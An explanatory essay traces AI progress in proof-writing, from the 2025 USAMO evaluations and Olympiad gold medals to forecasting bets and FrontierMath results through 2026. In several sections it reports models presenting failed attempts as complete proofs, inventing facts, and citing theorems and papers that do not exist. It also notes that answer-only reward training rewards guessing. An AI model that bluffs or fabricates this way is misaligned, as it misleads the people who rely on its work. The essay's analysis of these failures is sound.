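None of the 144 attempts by the first six models earned full marks. Price was no guide to quality, with o1-pro costing $228 to run and the May version of R1 costing 91 cents. The four stronger models got most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, averaged 6.5 out of 7 on Problem 1 but scored zero on three of the others. The graders sometimes knew which of the later models they were marking. Six problems are too few to rank the top four models, but the gap between those four and most of the rest is too large to be chance.

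### How the proofs went wrong

The graders recorded the first serious mistake in each failed solution. Most often it was a step that didn't follow from the previous ones or that the model hadn't justified. o3-mini frequently skipped a crucial step by calling it "trivial". Other solutions relied on a false assumption or a hopeless approach that the model repeated in all its attempts.

Some models also generalised from a special case. Problem 2 concerns a polynomial P of degree n, with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term, and a whole number k smaller than n. Every factor of P of degree k has at least one coefficient equal to zero, and contestants had to prove that P must then have a root that isn't a real number. Flash Thinking began sensibly by supposing that all the roots are real and looking for a factor with no zero coefficients, which would be a contradiction. But it then chose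 the roots itself, as 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. When k = 2, that gives the factor

(x − 1)(x − 2) = x² − 3x + 2

which has no zero coefficients. The same works for any k, because the roots are all positive. Flash Thinking concluded that no such P can have only real roots. But suppose two of the roots are 1 and −1. Then

(x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1

and the x term has disappeared. A proof has to show that some suitable factor exists whatever the real roots are, and by choosing only positive roots, the model had avoided the hard part.

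Problem 5 produced a stranger mistake. It asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

(1/(n + 1)) · [C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ]

is a whole number for every positive n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The answer is all even k. QwQ reached this answer, then wrote that the problem "requires a boxed answer" and put a box around the number 2. Nothing in the problem mentions a box. Developers often instruct models to box their final answers during training so that a program can find them, and QwQ did so here out of habit. It earned no points on Problem 5 in any of its attempts.

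The models were relatively good at routine algebra, though R1 made more mistakes than the others. On the same problem, it rejected k = 4 because it calculated the sum for n = 7 as 1,894,391. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is divisible by 8. R1 could have caught the mistake, because each term appears twice, so the sum must be even.

Worse, Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems and papers that don't seem to exist, including in all four of its attempts at Problem 6.

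Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models nearly always presented failed attempts as complete proofs. The only notable exceptions were two attempts by o3.

### The same result on 455 older problems

Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, tested five models on a much larger set, all 455 problems from the 2009 to 2023 shortlists from which the organisers choose the problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven evaluators labelled every solution correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each evaluator was a former national-level olympiad medallist or had, or was studying for, a relevant PhD. R1 did best, with 3.8% correct, followed by o3-mini with 3.3% and o1 with 1.9%. Gemini 2.0 and o1-mini didn't solve any. The models did this badly even though the problems had been online for years and they may well have trained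 on the solutions.

In four of the five models, the most common fault was an invented fact. For example, one problem involves n blocks that each weigh at least 1 and together weigh 2n. The task is to prove that for any r from 0 to 2n − 2, some of the blocks have a total weight between r and r + 2. One model's answer included the claim that any two different totals must be at least 1 apart. That's false for blocks weighing 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.5, since the first two differ by only 0.5. Even if true, it wouldn't help, because the proof needs an upper limit on the gaps between totals and the claim only gives a lower limit.

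Mahdavi and colleagues also had the models mark solutions. R1 accepted 48% of the correct ones and 43% of the incorrect ones, and o1-mini accepted more of the incorrect ones. When the researchers showed the models one correct and one incorrect solution and told them so, the best model picked the correct one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Right answers without proofs

Some of the shortlist problems require a final answer as well as a proof. R1 got 63.2% of those answers right, but none of its solutions with a right answer was fully correct. o3-mini got 48.3% right, and about one in seven of those solutions was correct.

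Another of the problems shows how this can happen. The task is to find every function f from whole numbers to whole numbers (including negative ones) such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. A model tried only straight-line functions, f(n) = kn + c. Substituting these into the equation gives k² = 2k, so k is 0 or 2, and the solutions are f(n) = 0 and f(n) = 2n + c for any c. This answer is complete and correct, but most of the problem is proving that no other functions work, and the model dismissed the others by remarking that they lead to conditions that are "difficult to satisfy".

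A program that checks only the final answer, like the one used to train R1-Zero, would give this solution full marks. Training with such a program therefore does little to discourage guessing from small cases, and it can't use problems that have no final answer. Both Petrov et al. and Mahdavi et al. suspected that this training partly caused the failures they saw.

But olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the low scores could reflect difficulty. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) separated difficulty from proof-writing ability by grading the proofs that models gave on final-answer problems. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two had similar scores on answers alone. Difficulty can't explain these drops, because the problems were the same. Final-answer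 scores were therefore a poor guide to proof writing. Gemini's small drop suggests that the gap isn't inevitable, though Google may have trained it on proofs.

### What critics concluded

Petrov and colleagues wrote that current models "are still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that language models are "incapable of verifying" solutions written by language models.

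On 5 April, Marcus and Davis responded to the USAMO results in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* (2025). Their main complaint was that the models were "never able to recognize when they had not solved the problem". They argued that the important challenge was "to get them to say 'I give up' when they can't", rather than to raise USAMO scores. They wrote that a poor score was no disgrace, and that many professional mathematicians would find the problems difficult.

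Lucas Nestler, an AI researcher, responded to the study by accusing Petrov and colleagues of faking their results. As evidence, he posted a proof of Problem 2 by o3, but the proof was invalid. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, made the more serious objection that better prompts might get better results. Marcus and Davis saw some truth in this but wanted evidence, and they had seen none that any prompt makes a model admit failure.

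The Open Proof Corpus, completed that June, mostly supported them. It contains 5,062 proofs by six models, and 13 human judges marked each as correct or incorrect. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect proofs included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3. Three of the four models tested as judges were also less accurate on their own proofs than on any other model's. o3's verdicts were right for 76.9% of its own proofs and at least 84.8% of each other model's.

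The claim that models can't verify proofs held up less well. On a test set of 292 proofs from the corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time. Rejecting every proof would have scored 64%, and two human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time. Judging a proof correct or incorrect, as in this test, is easier than awarding marks out of seven, but GPT-5 still did far better than the near-random guessing that Mahdavi and colleagues had found.

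### Drafting, checking and repairing

Once models could spot mistakes in proofs, developers could use that ability to get better proofs. The simplest way is to have a model write several proofs and pick the best. In the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini's single attempts at a set of hard problems were correct 26% of the time. When it wrote eight proofs and chose one through a tournament of pairwise comparisons, the chosen proof was correct 47% of the time.

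In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) also had the model repair its proofs. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools and followed a five-step procedure.

1. Gemini writes a solution. The prompt tells it that a right answer with flawed reasoning counts as a failure, and that it should present a partial result if it can't find a full proof.
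2. Gemini reviews and improves its draft.
3. With a new prompt, Gemini acts as a grader. It lists errors and gaps in the argument but doesn't try to fix them.
4. Gemini can then check the list and remove any false alarms.
5. Gemini revises the solution, and the process returns to step 3.

The program accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times. The second step helps because Gemini could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request and almost always ran out during the first draft.

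With this procedure, Gemini solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had scored 31.6% on the same problems when it wrote 32 solutions to each and chose the best. In the first version of the experiment, Huang and Yang told Gemini to use induction on one problem and coordinates on another. They later got solutions to both without these hints, using more computation. The MathArena team then ran the published code on a new contest for university students. Gemini scored 94.5% with the procedure, compared with 57.7% alone.

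These results partly vindicate Bryan. But careful prompting wasn't enough, since Huang and Yang found that the first drafts were mostly poor and that the improvement came from repeated checking. The procedure also failed on Problem 6 with Gemini, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about how tiles can lie on a grid, even though the prompt had told it not to hide gaps in its reasoning. According to Epoch AI (2025), Problem 6 was the only hard problem in an unusually lopsided year, so five out of six is a little less impressive than it sounds.

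### Rewarding the argument

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues changed the training itself. They first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatally flawed. The closer the verifier's score was to the expert's, the more reward it received. But it could give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that weren't there, so the researchers trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real.

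They then trained a model to write a proof and assess it. Leaving aside a check on the format, the reward was

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. Suppose the proof is fatally flawed, so s = 0. If the model calls it perfect, then s′ = 1 and the reward is 0. If it admits the failure and correctly explains the fault, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns the full 1. Training of this kind directly rewards the admission that Marcus and Davis had asked for.

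The finished model also solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the proofs. For these results, the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The contests were already over when DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included some of the solutions. Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to completely solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

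### One year later

In March 2026, MathArena repeated the USAMO test on that year's problems. Enterprise DNA (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, or 40 of 42 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 47%, and Step-3.5-Flash, an open model, 44.6%.

Unlike in 2025, three language models graded the proofs and people settled the models' disagreements, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* (2026). Automatic grading had worked poorly when Petrov and colleagues tried it in 2025. Human graders gave o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. Models have since become better graders, but when Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, none of the 20 models they tested matched the level of agreement between two human experts (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026).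 GPT-5.4's exact score of 95.24% therefore deserves some caution. But the graders gave Claude less than half marks, so they weren't accepting everything, and even a large grading error would leave GPT-5.4 far above the 5% of a year earlier.

The March 2025 finding was correct but soon out of date. The first six models couldn't write olympiad proofs, and the graders explained why in detail in their notes. Within weeks, a newer model had scored about five times as high as the best of them, and the Olympiad golds followed in July. The scores have held up better than the judgement that models were "still far" from rigorous olympiad reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.5% in the later version of the study. That summer, Huang and Yang used it to solve five Olympiad problems with no additional training, only a procedure for checking and repairing its work, though they may have used a slightly later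 version of the model. Much of the ability was already there, but asking for a proof in one go didn't reveal it.

Marcus and Davis's complaint remained valid for longer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tested it almost directly by asking models to prove statements that recent research had shown to be false. On the August 2026 set, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have a proof. On a companion set of questions with definite answers, it labelled all its wrong answers as guesses. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the comparison, still sometimes claimed to have proved something when it hadn't.

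## How did predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad turn out?

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how predictable AI progress is, looked for something to bet on and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano first gave a 4% chance that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025, then raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs.

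*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the final terms of a bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, within the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave a probability below 4% that an AI could solve the hardest problem at any of those Olympiads.

Yudkowsky's figure of 16% was also fairly low, so a gold medal would surprise both of them, though it would surprise Christiano more, at 8%. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if it happened. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, and log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1. If it didn't happen, Christiano would earn only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. One bet at these odds is weak evidence about whose view of AI is better.

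Forecasters on Metaculus were about as doubtful as Christiano, giving an AI roughly an 8% chance of meeting the challenge by 2025. In July 2021, their median date for a gold medal was 2043. It moved to 2029 by July 2022, 2028 by July 2023 and 2026 by July 2024. Most of the change came in the first year, which ended just after Google released Minerva, though other results may have contributed.

### The 2022 tournament

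The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks, such as AI and nuclear war, and superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, including four about AI test results. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

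| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. They weren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four scores, so it may be fairer to count this as one large mistake. It's hard to blame the mistake on a lack of information, because most of the tournament took place after Google had published Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH.

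Both the superforecasters and the experts expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That rule had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, but the forecasters' extra judgement didn't help them on AI.

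### Two more bets

Also in 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to a post's estimate of a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They thought the estimate was strongly overstated, listed seven tasks as a test, and offered to bet against rapid progress by 2026. Two people accepted, and by November 2022 Barnett expected to lose. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, more than a year and a half before the Olympiad golds.

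One of the two bettors gave the reasons on the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The bettor's expected dates for advanced AI had been too late, and the bettor hadn't noticed that existing trends already implied losing the bet unless progress slowed a lot.

The other bet, between azsantosk and Michael Vassar, was directly about the Olympiad. azsantosk (2023) announced it in May of that year in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. The terms resembled those of a Metaculus question, except that a closed-source AI would also count. azsantosk thought there was plenty of room for improvement, and expected it to come from search, because models of the time wrote one line of reasoning to the end and, if it failed, started again without keeping any partial progress.

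Some commenters objected that a model could train on old olympiad problems and then be given similar ones in the contest. Others replied that human contestants also practise on old problems and still find the new ones very hard. One commenter estimated a 30–35% chance that an AI never trained on such problems would win gold by 2026.

### Five problems out of six

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that their model had scored 35 out of 42 on the July 2025 Olympiad, which was the cut-off for gold. Both models got full marks on the first five problems and no points on the sixth.

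OpenAI used an unreleased experimental reasoning model. The company said the model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google used a version of Gemini Deep Think. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that this model also worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. A year earlier, Google's specialised systems had earned a silver-medal score, but experts had to translate the problems for them, and the systems took two to three days.

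No language model found the right answer to problem 6, let alone a proof, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Only 6 of the 630 human contestants fully solved it. The problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112, far fewer than the 4,048 tiles needed for the obvious plan of leaving the diagonal uncovered. On a 4 × 4 grid, the diagonal plan takes six tiles, but five are enough if the uncovered squares in the four rows are in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3. A 2 × 2 tile then fits in the middle, with four 1 × 2 tiles around it in a pinwheel.

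An OpenAI researcher said that its model had recognised that it didn't have a correct solution to problem 6. Epoch AI found this plausible. If it's true, the model admitted failure instead of bluffing, as Marcus and Davis had asked for in April.

The publicly available models did much worse. The best was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 13 out of 42 in MathArena's test, and none of the other four averaged above 7. Balunovic and colleagues still reported scores below 40% on this exam after adding GPT-5 to the comparison in August. Someone who said in July 2025 that the available chatbots couldn't win an Olympiad medal was therefore right, at least when people used them without a procedure like Huang and Yang's.

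### Who marked the papers?

OpenAI recruited three former Olympiad medallists, who marked its model's proofs independently and then agreed on the scores. The Olympiad's own graders marked the proofs by Google's model. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed Google's score and said that graders found most of the solutions easy to follow.

One coordinator, the American olympiad coach Evan Chen, described the normal marking process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). The coordinators first solve each problem and write a detailed marking scheme. They and the leaders of each national team then read the students' scripts separately and meet to agree on a score. The leaders argue for their students, while the coordinators try to treat every country alike.

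*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes AI company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. It adds that the contest had no formal rules for AI entries. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader called any claim of "official" grading a misrepresentation at best, because asking a few individual coordinators isn't the same as going through the full process. Dolinar's statement supports Google's score better than marks from a few coordinators would, but it's unclear how closely the marking of Google's solutions followed the procedure for students.

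OpenAI was criticised mainly for its timing. The volunteer grader complained that an AI company had announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals, which distracted from them and led competitors to rush out their own results. Companies that cooperated with the organisers had agreed to wait until 28 July, though Google later got permission to announce on 21 July. OpenAI hadn't joined that agreement. Its researcher Noam Brown said a member of the Olympiad's board had asked the company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so.

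Both companies published their proofs, so anyone with the right training could check them. Epoch AI found no logical gaps in the solutions to the first five problems. The scores therefore seem correct, despite the arguments over etiquette and certification.

### An unusually easy five

Before the contest, Epoch AI warned that medals are "a fickle metric", because the score needed for gold changes every year and people and models find different problems hard. Afterwards, it used Chen's difficulty ratings to argue that the 2025 exam could hardly have revealed much. Higher ratings mean harder problems, and 50 is "brutal".

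| Problem | Rating | Area | How the gold-level models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | Solved by grinding through calculations |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Solved much as people solve it |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Solved much as people solve it |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Solved much as people solve it |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Not solved |

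An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single very hard one. Only one other paper since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. On these ratings, the gold medals showed only that the models' ability lay somewhere between 25 and 50. Google had already reported ability in the lower part of that range in May, when it announced that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30.

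Chen's experience with problem 3 supports this. Chen woke at five in the morning, tried the problem before breakfast, and had a full solution within an hour. Chen normally feels lucky to solve an Olympiad's third problem in four and a half hours.

Epoch AI also looked at how the models got their answers. In problem 1, a person can see that a line must run along one side of a triangle of points, and that removing it leaves a smaller version of the same triangle. The models used paragraphs of algebra to make this one-sentence step, perhaps because they lack the spatial intuition that makes it obvious.

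The argument is a good reply to the idea that the golds revealed a new kind of creativity, but a weaker defence of the forecasters, who were predicting whether a model would win a medal, not how hard the problems would be. Epoch AI did not dismiss the result. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, and all five were complete proofs, which is a real gain in reliability. Greg Burnham, who wrote both of Epoch AI's pieces, acknowledged that language models had improved at proofs sooner than he expected.

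### What a score means when the rules change

Terence Tao argued that students who couldn't reliably win bronze under the usual rules might reliably win gold under different ones. They might get days for each problem, use software and textbooks, or work together. Their team leader might rewrite the questions, steer them away from dead ends, submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if no solution was good enough. Tao declined to comment on any company's result unless the company had disclosed its methods before the contest.

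Some of these changes clearly don't apply to the 2025 golds, since both companies reported that their models kept to the time limit and used the official wording. Other changes do apply to Google's model, which explored several solutions in parallel and combined them, so it could do far more than four and a half hours of work within the time limit. Google had also given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions. The companies didn't reveal how much computing power they used, and Dolinar said that the Olympiad couldn't check this or rule out human involvement.

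Tao's point matters most when comparing one AI with another, or an AI with a student. It matters less when judging a forecast that gave a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025, unless the forecasters meant to exclude parallel work. If some companies had quietly withdrawn, the companies as a group would look more reliable than they were, but any success would still count.

Emily Riehl, the mathematician who wrote the Scientific American essay, was more worried about what people would infer from the medals. A research problem can take nine years, compared with the nine hours of an Olympiad. When Riehl asked models about her own field, they were usually right about standard topics but subtly wrong about frontier research, and they all made the same mistake about one kind of infinite-dimensional structure. She wouldn't trust a model's proof that she couldn't verify herself. Her essay was too hard on the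 public models when it reported that none had produced a completely correct solution. Epoch AI and Chen both record that Gemini 2.5 Pro or another public model had solved problem 3.

In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus and Davis (2025) called the models' gold-medal performance "awfully impressive". Davis had placed sixth in the USA Mathematical Olympiad as a student, so his praise carries weight. But they thought it "preposterous" of Bubeck to compare the result to the moon landing, since 26 students had scored higher than the models and 45 had the same score.

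Marcus and Davis mainly doubted whether the methods would work outside the Olympiad. OpenAI said it had used general techniques, not a system built for the competition, but gave almost no details. Its model also wrote strangely, like someone muttering reassurances during an unprepared talk, and solved the geometry problem with more than 300 lines of algebra. Marcus and Davis took the style as a sign that this wasn't simply a standard language model. They saw little reason to assume that unknown techniques would generalise, and wanted outside scientists to test the systems. That was reasonable in July 2025, when neither model was available to the public.

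### Full marks in Shanghai

The 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai was a better test of whether models could solve the hardest problems. Seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. At least two AI entries did too, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Standard. The two were Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote.

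The conditions were clearer than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and the companies had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited any human intervention and that the Olympiad's organisers did the grading. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes Xiaohongshu's model as the lightest of three related models.

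Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on the same problems and published a fuller account in the model's system card, a document that reports a model's test results. Claude wrote four separate solutions to each of the six problems, without tools and with at most 256,000 tokens per attempt. Three language models judged the solutions, using marking schemes that a model had written and Anthropic had checked against published solutions. A solution counted as correct only if all three judges accepted it, and all 24 passed. Human experts also marked the first solution to each problem and gave each one 7 out of 7.

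This design answers the complaint about choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic had fixed in advance which solutions the experts would see, and the judges marked the other 18 correct too. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would get 24 out of 24 only about 8% of the time. One weakness is that Anthropic ran the test on its own model. One attempt also hit the token limit, and Anthropic had to rerun it with less reasoning.

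The results don't seem to be due to an easy exam. The cut-off for gold fell from 35 the year before to 29, so students as a whole found it harder to score points. Claude Opus 5 is a general model that Anthropic sells for programming and office work, which largely settles Marcus and Davis's doubt about whether Olympiad performance needs a specialised system.

Other tests were less careful but had similar results. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math, and reported full marks for all four. The software company Cline looked for the cheapest way to reach a gold-medal score, using graders who didn't know which model had written each proof. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cut-off. This was only one run, but the model's weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware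 can run it.

### Settling the bets

Yudkowsky won the main part of the bet with Christiano, though the result is disputable under the strict rules. Those rules came from an existing competition, the IMO Grand Challenge, which required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the IMO, and neither company had done so. But Yudkowsky had objected to this requirement during the original exchange, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and had bet only that the technical capability would exist.

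Christiano's other condition was that the AI exist before the contest. In a later comment on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that a long delay before the result would be suspicious, because developers might have adjusted the system to suit the problems. OpenAI and Google both announced their results within a week of the exam.

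Christiano was right about the hardest problem. The bet defined this as problem 6, with exceptions for some combinations of topics, and no AI solved problem 6 in 2025. Google's AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, but one of the exceptions applied that year. Because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof didn't solve it. The models that got full marks in Shanghai did so a year after the bet's deadline.

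Metaculus's median forecast from July 2021 was 18 years too late, while the one from July 2024 was off by a year. If the question had required an open-source model, it would not yet have resolved in July 2025. Cline's result suggests that public models had reached the standard by July 2026.

azsantosk's bet with Vassar had no such complication. It allowed closed-source models and ran to 2026, so the 2025 golds were enough to win it. The reasoning behind it was partly right as well. Deep Think did explore several lines of argument at once and combine them, as azsantosk had hoped a better search method would. azsantosk also expected better search to help models learn from their own attempts at tasks with checkable solutions, but OpenAI and Google revealed too little about their training to show whether this had happened.

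## How did predictions about research mathematics fare before September 2026?

As models improved at contests, many sceptics came to believe, with good reason, that models would succeed at contests but not at research. A contest problem has a known solution and needs only a limited set of techniques. Willison (2025), writing in the week of the Olympiad golds, quoted Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who pointed out that good research takes months or years. Litt listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles.

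This view was expressed in three different kinds of statement. Terence Tao made a forecast about a particular test, Litt made a bet with odds and a deadline, and the logician Joel David Hamkins described his own experience of using the models. A result that counts against one of these statements may not bear on the others.

### Tao and FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, November 2024) introduced a test of several hundred new problems. Over 60 mathematicians helped create it, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The problems were unpublished, so models couldn't have trained on them. Each has an exact answer, such as a very large number, that a program can check. The chance of guessing it is less than 1%. Six leading models tried the problems with access to Python, and none solved more than 2%.

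Epoch AI, which runs the test, showed Tao some of the research-level problems. In the comment published with the announcement, Tao said that in the near term basically the only way to solve them without a real expert in the area was to combine a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, with AI and algebra software. The better-known version of the forecast, that the problems would "resist AIs for several years", appears on AI World, which applies it to Tier 3. Tao was therefore talking about AI working on the hardest problems in the original set without a capable person.

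Epoch AI describes Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, which it added in 2025, as research-level. The first full version had 300 problems in the lower tiers and 50 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Twelve are public samples, and the rest are for testing.

Later scores appear in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in autumn 2026.

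| When | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | o4-mini | – | 6.3% | AI World |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | The Decoder |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | OpenAI |

Tier 4 now has 41 test problems, so the last score means that GPT-6 Astra got 40 of them right.

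The last two rows use a corrected version of the test. At the launch, Epoch AI had reviewed a random sample of problems a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. In June 2026 it addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A correct solution to a faulty problem could have been marked wrong, so some of the jump in 2026 may come from the corrections. The errors may also have affected the earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which was based on running GPT-5 on the test 32 times to see how many problems it could solve at least once.

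A separate worry is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, owns the 300 original problems and has the solutions to most of them. Of the 48 problems in the older Tier 4 test set, OpenAI has access to 28, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 (25%) and 11 of the 20 (55%), whereas leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern. On the lower tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant. Claude Fable 5's score is more reassuring because its developer, Anthropic, has no such access.

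Tao's forecast of "several years" failed in less than two. Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, was further off in suggesting that AI might not solve some of the problems for 50 years, though GPT-6 Astra still missed one. But these scores don't show that a model can do research, because a program checks only the final answer, which the person who set the problem already knows.

Tao's views on research itself were more mixed. According to AI Beat (2026), he predicted in 2023 that the AI of 2026, used properly, would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". In interviews around the launch of FrontierMath, Epoch AI asked when AI might do research unassisted. Tao thought this very unlikely within three to four years, and expected people to need a lot of experience working with AI first. Richard Borcherds, another Fields Medalist, guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in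 about ten years, and neither his deadline nor Tao's has passed.

### Litt's bet

In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to produce top-quality papers by 2030. Besiroglu had lost an earlier bet by expecting AI to progress too slowly. Litt offered odds of 3:1. A bet at those odds breaks even at a probability of 25%, so Litt was putting the chance that AI would succeed at 25% or less.

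Besiroglu (2025) gave the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*. By March 2030, the best models must be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal, published in 2025. They must do it without detailed guidance and for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge.

Around the turn of 2026, Litt told Epoch AI that the models must also be able to do it repeatedly. Finding "one weird example" that disproves a major conjecture wouldn't be enough, though a proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably would. He still put the probability at about 25% or a little higher.

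Litt's reasons were mostly practical. He thought the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as an easy or medium Olympiad problem. He doubted that models had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two, and when he asked them for ideas on deep open problems, he almost always got nonsense. No model could do a task that takes a person six months. He expected models to produce high-quality mathematics once they could do such tasks in software engineering, because he didn't think mathematics was special in this respect.

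### "Basically zero"

Hamkins works at Notre Dame and is the highest-rated user of the research forum MathOverflow. On 31 December 2025, he said of AI, "I haven't found it helpful at all, basically zero" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Infinity, Paradoxes, Gödel Incompleteness & the Mathematical Multiverse*). He had tried several systems, including paid ones, and typically got wrong answers. When he pointed out the exact error, the reply would still be that the argument was fine.

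He limited the claim to the systems of the time and his own mathematical work, since he found AI very useful for programming. He also said that several mathematicians he greatly respected found it helpful for mathematics, and wondered whether he was using it badly or whether the ideas were really coming from the mathematicians themselves.

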